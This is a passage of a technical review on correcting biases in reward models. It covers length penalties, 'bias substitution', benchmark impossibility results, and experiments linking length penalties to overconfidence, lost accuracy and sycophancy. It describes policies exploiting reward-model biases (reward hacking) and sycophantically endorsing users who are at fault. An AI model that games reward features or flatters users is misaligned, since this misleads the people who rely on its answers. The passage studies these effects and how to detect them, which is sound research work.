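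The researchers traced most of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal. These pairs were useful for training, but they also looked like evidence for rewarding length. Reweighting cut their average weight to 0.27 and reversed the labels of more than a quarter of them. When the researchers set all 2,112 weights back to 1, accuracy on these questions recovered to 83.0%, and the gain on the hard split remained.

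Balancing the data by length can discard useful information in a similar way. Bu and colleagues found that it lowered the reward model's accuracy and led to a policy that judges liked less. If the longer answer wins in 6,000 of 10,000 pairs, balancing means dropping 2,000 of those pairs. The reward model also can no longer use length to break ties, even though choosing the longer answer when nothing else separates the two would match the original labels 60% of the time.

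Lower accuracy alone does not prove that balancing was a mistake, since a successfully corrected reward model should match the labels less often when labellers favour answers just for being long. The judges also rated the policy lower, which is stronger evidence of harm, though judges can share the labellers' preference for length.

Bu and colleagues therefore make the length correction depend on the prompt. To see why this can help, suppose a reward model adds 0.002 points per token to every answer. The extra detail is worth that much in explanations but nothing in answers to simple factual questions. In the earlier length model with β = 0.1, subtracting 0.001 per token everywhere leaves factual answers 25 tokens too long and explanations 25 tokens too short. Subtracting 0.002 per token on factual questions and nothing on requests for an explanation gives both kinds of answer the right length.

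Estimating how much detail each kind of prompt deserves is difficult because the labels may reflect both real quality and a taste for length. The fifteen-target version of reweighting similarly tries to treat each type of question separately, using targets taken from a benchmark. It solved a known problem by keeping accuracy on the alarming but harmless questions at 94.6%, compared with 52.2% for the three-target version. But it gained 4 points less on the hard split and lost 3 points more on RewardBench 2 than the three-target version did.

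## Does removing one bias push the model towards another?

Reweighting the training pairs against length also made a reward model more favourable to needless refusals, which tend to be short. Lamparth and colleagues argue that side effects like this are a general risk of correcting one bias at a time. They use the term "bias substitution" for cases where correcting one spurious feature shifts the policy's behaviour on another without increasing true reward.

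### Why one correction can move two features

Expressing doubt usually takes extra words, so a policy's shorter answers tend to sound more confident. If a developer reduces the reward for length, the policy writes more short answers, and its writing sounds more confident on average.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate if the features of the reference policy's answers follow normal distributions. When a developer subtracts g points of reward per token,

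change in a feature's mean = −g · Cov(feature, length) / β,

where the covariance is over the reference policy's answers. Suppose the standard deviation is 50 tokens for length and 10 percentage points for stated confidence, and the correlation between them is −0.3. The covariance is then −0.3 × 50 × 10 = −150. With g = 0.002 and β = 0.1, the correction shortens the mean answer by 50 tokens and raises mean confidence by 3 points.

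The formula has no term for how much the reward model rewards confidence. In this simple model, the correction leaves that reward unchanged, and confidence rises because shorter answers tend to be more confident. It would rise even if the reward model didn't reward it. Lamparth and colleagues instead describe the correction as redirecting optimisation pressure from length to confidence.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

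To test for substitution in a real policy, Lamparth and colleagues tuned Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO against Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model that led RewardBench 2. They subtracted a length penalty from the reward:

r'(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · tokens / 100.

The experiments used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each. All twelve runs used prompts from UltraFeedback, a general instruction dataset, and lasted 600 steps with β = 0.02.

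They then asked each policy 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset with short free-form answers, and had it state the probability that each answer was right. They also asked 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. To measure sycophancy, they used the "Are you sure?" task from SycophancyEval and counted how often the policy replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
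|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers abandoned | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, answers became 34 tokens shorter, stated confidence rose by 4 points and TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points. Confidence also became a poorer guide to accuracy, as the chance that a random correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. These changes were statistically significant, but the changes in MMLU accuracy and sycophancy were not. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed close to the starting model's, so the penalty seems to have caused the damage.

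Most of the new overconfidence came from the fall in accuracy. Mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points at λ = 0 and by 43 points at λ = 8. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 extra points, and higher confidence for only 4. The 4-point rise in stated confidence is also unlikely to have caused the 15-point fall in accuracy. The experiment shows that the penalty had a serious side effect, but it is weaker evidence that the policy replaced one bias with the other.

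The cause of the lost accuracy is unclear. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure whether the penalised policies declined to answer more often. They consider this unlikely, partly because the grader compared answers with a key, but a refusal would not match the key either. They also didn't test whether the tuned policies earned more reward for sounding confident. As indirect evidence, they cite Fein and colleagues' finding that reward models penalise hedged correct answers. The two papers share authors, so the evidence isn't independent.

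The penalty was also very strong. At λ = 8, an answer with 100 extra tokens needed a reward model score eight points higher to break even. For comparison, Skywork-Qwen-8B, a related reward model, scored good answers on RewardBench 2 an average of 10.7 points above bad ones. Tuning without a penalty had added only 12 tokens. Setting λ to 8 cut 34 tokens from that length, leaving answers 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's. At λ = 4, answers were close to their original length, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were at or below the threshold of significance. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to having only four runs per setting, which is plausible. But clear harm appeared only when the penalty removed much more length than tuning had added.

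The size of the harm is also uncertain, because there were only four runs. The 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 is 29% to 52%. For sycophancy, each interval is about 11 or 12 points wide, so the experiment could have missed a change of several points.

### Other evidence for substitution

The experiment covers only one prompt dataset, one policy and one reward model. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Miao and colleagues that applied the same kind of length penalty to three policies with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The penalised policies still got worse late in training, apparently because they refused too many requests. Miao and colleagues showed this with examples but did not compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalised policy.

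Skywork-Llama-8B appears to have other biases that a policy could exploit. In an audit by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, it rewarded 10 of 17 suspect features that a language-model judge disfavoured, including triple spaces between words and invented supporting details. The audit did not cover confidence or involve tuning a policy, so it shows only that a policy would have had other ways to raise its reward.

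A length penalty doesn't always do this much harm. In *side effects of length penalty in rl*, Luc Feron and a co-author penalised long reasoning while training Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on maths problems. The models' reasoning became more faithful on a test that puts hints in multiple-choice questions, although the researchers had expected it to leave out important steps. They found some laziness and shortcuts, but nothing they considered too concerning. This wasn't a replication, because the penalty applied to the models' reasoning and the task was maths. A closer test would repeat the TriviaQA measurements with another reward model and a penalty just strong enough to return answers to their original length.

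### Six possible outcomes

To classify a correction, Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy tuned with the original reward to one tuned with the corrected reward. They check whether the true reward changed and whether the mean of any spurious feature other than the targeted one changed.

| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature moves |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
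| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

A contaminated success improves the policy overall but also changes another spurious feature. Lamparth and colleagues single it out because it is easy to mistake for a clean success. The next correction may then have to address the other feature.

Overcorrection is defined more narrowly in this table than elsewhere because it excludes any case in which another spurious feature changes. For example, if a length penalty removed useful explanations and slightly raised confidence, the result would count as harmful bias substitution, even if the missing explanations caused all the harm. The length-penalty experiment also counts as harmful bias substitution because accuracy fell and confidence rose, whether or not the two changes had the same cause.

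In practice, "stays the same" means that a change is within the margin of error, so the classification depends on the size of the study. A small study may miss a real shift, while a study that tracks many features is likely to find some by chance. With 20 independent features and a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Lamparth and colleagues accept extra false alarms because they consider a missed substitution worse.

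### Why a fixed test set cannot tell them apart

Benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench score a reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such score can always distinguish a successful correction from a contaminated success, bias substitution or overcorrection. This holds even if the benchmark has the true reward of every test answer.

Their proof uses an example in which each answer has three features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. Each feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The true reward is quality, but the reward model scores

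r = length + confidence + quality.

On the test set, the three features are independent. The correction subtracts length, leaving

r' = confidence + quality.

The corrected score no longer depends on length at all, and a developer who looks at the test set sees exactly the intended change.

The effect on the policy depends on how the features go together in the reference policy's answers. If those answers follow a normal distribution, the optimal policy's mean for each feature is

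mean of feature = Σ (weight of other feature in the reward × covariance with it) / β,

where the sum also includes the feature itself, whose covariance with itself is 1. Take β = 1 and a reference policy in which length has a correlation of 0.5 with confidence and 0.25 with quality, while confidence and quality are uncorrelated. Under the original reward, the tuned policy's mean confidence is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and its mean quality is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Under the corrected reward, length has no weight, so both means are 1. The correction has lowered quality by 0.25 and moved confidence by 0.5, which makes it harmful bias substitution.

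The table shows the same calculation for four reference policies. Each arrow goes from the policy tuned with the original reward to the one tuned with the corrected reward.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Mean confidence | Mean quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Successful correction |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Contaminated success |
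| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 → 1 | 1.25 → 1 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 → 1 | 1.5 → 1 | Overcorrection |

The test answers, their scores and their true rewards are identical in all four cases, so any benchmark score computed from them is too. The outcomes differ because the reference policies differ, and the test set contains no information about the reference policy. Adding more questions or a separate sycophancy section to the benchmark doesn't change this. Mean length also falls by exactly 1 in every case, so checking that the policy's answers became shorter wouldn't distinguish the cases either.

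The corrected policies have the same mean confidence and quality in all four rows, so a developer who measured those two features only after the correction could not distinguish the outcomes. The rows differ in how the policy would have behaved under the original reward.

The theorem shows that a test-set score can mislead, but not how often. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Benchmark accuracy is therefore useful for choosing between reward models of very different quality, but much less reliable for judging whether a particular correction worked, since a correction may barely change accuracy.

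### When the test set changes the correction

The test set can also affect the correction, because developers often use it to estimate how much to subtract. Lamparth and colleagues give an example in which the reward includes both length and length squared, again measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's mean. If the test answers have average length, the estimated slope is 1.0, so the correction makes length less rewarding. If they are 1.5 standard deviations shorter on average, they fall in a range where reward decreases with length. The estimated slope is then −1.4, so the correction makes length more rewarding.

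With the same reward model and reference policy, the first correction lowers true reward by 0.10 and the second raises it by 0.14. Both also change another spurious feature, so the first is a harmful bias substitution and the second is a contaminated success. A developer could check for this problem by estimating the correction on two different sets of answers and comparing the resulting policies.

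### What extra measurements are enough

A second theorem states that a developer can identify the outcome by measuring how true reward and every other spurious feature change between the policy tuned with the original reward and the one tuned with the corrected reward. The proof is short because these changes define the outcomes. The result also applies to DPO and its variants, since it requires only the policies from before and after the correction.

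True reward is the harder of the two to measure, and the outcome of the length-penalty experiment depends on which benchmark stands in for it. The penalty did no significant harm to MMLU accuracy, so by that measure the outcome is neutral bias substitution, but it is harmful if measured by TriviaQA accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues chose TriviaQA, which is reasonable for a policy meant to answer questions, but neither test measures the quality of advice or explanations.

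AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena evaluate the policy's own answers, so the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to them. They can estimate the change in quality, but they don't report whether confidence or sycophancy changed.

A developer can also avoid training the two policies. If the test answers come from the reference policy and β is known, the developer can estimate how each tuned policy would behave by reweighting those answers. This means weighting each answer in proportion to exp(r/β) for the original reward and exp(r'/β) for the corrected reward, with the weights for each prompt summing to 1. The weighted averages then estimate the features and true reward of the two optimal policies. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their impossibility proof relies on a test set that differs from the reference policy's answers, as standard benchmarks do.

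Reweighting becomes unreliable when tuning makes rare answers common. In the substitution example, the policy tuned with the original reward has a KL divergence of 2.25 nats from the reference policy. A few answers receive most of the weight, and 1,000 sampled answers are equivalent to about 1,000 / e^4.5, or 11, direct samples from the tuned policy. At 0.5 nats, they would be equivalent to about 370. The method is practical for light tuning but needs very large samples for heavy tuning. Reweighting also describes the theoretical optimum, which real training only approximates.

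### What the definition counts as a bias

In the proof's example of bias substitution, the policy tuned with the original reward gave responses that were too long and too confident, and the correction reduced both length and confidence. True reward fell only because length was also correlated with quality. The definition counts a decrease in the other spurious feature as well as an increase, though few people would describe this as exchanging one bias for another.

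This objection doesn't affect the theorem. If the correlation between length and confidence is −0.5 instead of 0.5, mean confidence rises from 0.5 to 1 when the developer removes the reward for length. Quality still falls from 1.25 to 1, and the test set still looks the same. But the broad definition does affect how to read the labels. A correction that improved quality and reduced overconfidence would count as a contaminated success, although a developer would welcome both changes. Reports should give the direction of each shift and say whether it brought the feature closer to a sensible level.

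The definition is also based only on averages. Suppose a policy agrees with 90% of correct users and 30% of incorrect ones, and a correction changes these figures to 70% and 50%. If half of the users are correct, overall agreement stays at 60% even though sycophancy has become much worse. Measuring agreement with correct and incorrect users separately avoids this problem.

Developers must also decide which features are spurious. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if it carries no further information about true reward once the prompt and the other features are known. Length is often not spurious by this definition, because longer answers can contain more useful content. If a correction for sycophancy doubled the length of answers and true reward rose, it might therefore count as a clean success. Lamparth and colleagues note that their definition can miss cases like this, where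 one bias replaces another.

### What 30 published corrections measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in reward models or preference training. None reported enough to certify a successful correction.

- Five showed a fall in true reward in at least one setting. For two of these, calibration and projection, the evidence comes from the best-of-64 retest by Lamparth and colleagues themselves.
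- Twelve reported better policies but did not measure enough other features to rule out bias substitution.
- Thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers.

R-DPO, which adds a length penalty to DPO, is one of the five methods with a fall in true reward. At β = 0.05, it lowered the win rate on a summarisation dataset from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues described the drop as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. Each setting had only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

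Several of the twelve may well be clean successes, even though the evidence is not enough to certify them. Most of these papers appeared before anyone had proposed the criteria, and some were meant only to improve a reward model's accuracy. But the gap in the evidence is largest where length corrections are most likely to have side effects, because none of the 30 works measured the confidence of the tuned policy's answers.

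Some studies have come closer. Crome, which trains on rewritten answers, measured refusals as well as length. In best-of-N sampling, its reward model raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.1 to 0.7 points compared with the standard one. BiasReducer, which wasn't in the survey, reported the quality, length and sycophancy of its tuned policies' answers, but its sycophancy test was too small to be conclusive.

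### Shorter advice and endorsement

A length penalty could increase sycophancy if sycophantic answers tend to be short. Lamparth and colleagues looked for this link in 14,375 answers from eight language models, using data that Cheng and colleagues released with their study of social sycophancy. Each answer responds to a post by someone whom other forum members had judged to be at fault.

They used two labels for sycophancy. For the endorsement label, a language-model judge read the answer and decided whether it endorsed the poster's actions. For the verdict label, they asked the same model separately whether the poster was at fault.

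After adjusting for the model and the post, endorsing answers were 124.5 characters, or roughly 20 words, shorter than the others (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0). With the verdict label, sycophantic answers were 15.0 characters shorter (interval 30.3 shorter to 0.3 longer), so the link to length was doubtful under that label.

The labels agreed on 72.1% of answers and disagreed on about 4,000. Some agreement would occur by chance. The verdict label marked 44.4% of answers as sycophantic and the endorsement label 38.7%, so two unrelated labels with these rates would agree on

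0.444 × 0.387 + 0.556 × 0.613 = 51.3%

of answers. Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement exceeds this, as a share of the largest possible excess. Here it is (72.1 − 51.3) / (100 − 51.3), or 0.43, which is only moderate. A model may blame the poster when asked for a verdict but still write a supportive answer, so the labels probably measure different things. The endorsement label is more relevant to length because it describes the answer whose length was measured.

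An earlier abstract by Lamparth and colleagues described this result as a link that reverses direction when human and language-model judges disagree. The later version omits this claim and notes that people supplied neither label. Forum members' judgements were used only to select the posts.

The study is observational, so it can't show that shortening an answer makes it more supportive. Criticism may take longer because the model has to explain what the poster did wrong. But a length penalty would favour short answers whatever the reason for their length, and in this dataset short answers endorse the user more often than long ones. This is the opposite of the usual picture, in which verbosity and sycophancy go together. For example, ARA's auditors found that exploits of the two lay close together in a reward model's hidden state.

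The length-penalty experiment didn't test this possibility, because it measured whether the policy abandoned correct factual answers, whereas the link between sycophancy and length appears in personal advice. A developer who penalises length in a model that gives advice should therefore check how often it endorses users who are in the wrong.

### Finding features that nobody chose to track

Even a careful comparison measures only the features on the developer's list. If a length penalty made a policy invent quotations and no one measured them, the correction could still appear successful. Lamparth and colleagues accept this limit and recommend that developers claim only "no substitution within the measured panel".

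Automated methods can suggest features to add. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, start from the answers of a policy before and after tuning. They train a network R to pick out the one tuned answer in a set that otherwise contains untuned answers to the same prompt:

P(answer i is the tuned one) = exp(R_i) / Σ exp(R_j).

To do this well, the network has to give high scores to whatever tuning made more common, so R acts as a reconstruction of the reward that shaped the policy. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, splits R into many features, only a few of which are active in any one answer. People can then work out what a feature represents by reading the answers that activate it most strongly.

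Beigi and colleagues report that the features they identified detect hacked answers with over 90% precision. However, their method identifies suspect features by comparing ordinary answers with a small set of known exploits, so it can find unexpected features behind a known kind of hacking more easily than it can find a new kind. To check for bias substitution, a developer could apply the first step to policies tuned with the original and corrected rewards. The reconstructed reward would then reflect whatever the correction had changed, including features that weren't on the list.

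### A checklist for reporting a correction

Lamparth and colleagues turn their results into a set of recommendations for anyone who publishes a correction. Besides testing two reference policies from different families, they recommend the following:

- **Compare policies.** Use best-of-N sampling or a short tuning run with both the original and the corrected reward. Measure quality with a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria.
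- **Track other features.** Report at least length, confidence and sycophancy, whichever of them the correction targets.
- **Measure bias within prompts.** A pooled correlation isn't enough.
- **Report the spread of scores.** In the three-feature example, subtracting length lowers the standard deviation of the reward on the test set from 1.73 to 1.41. Restoring the original spread without changing β would strengthen the tuning by 22%.
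- **Vary the strength.** If true reward doesn't rise, apply only a fraction c of the correction and try several values between 0 and 1. If some weaker version beats the original reward, the full correction was merely too strong. In the overcorrection example, quality changes by −0.5c, so every version does harm.
- **Use more than one test set.** Estimate the correction on answers labelled by people and on answers labelled by a language model, then check whether the resulting policies fall into the same category.
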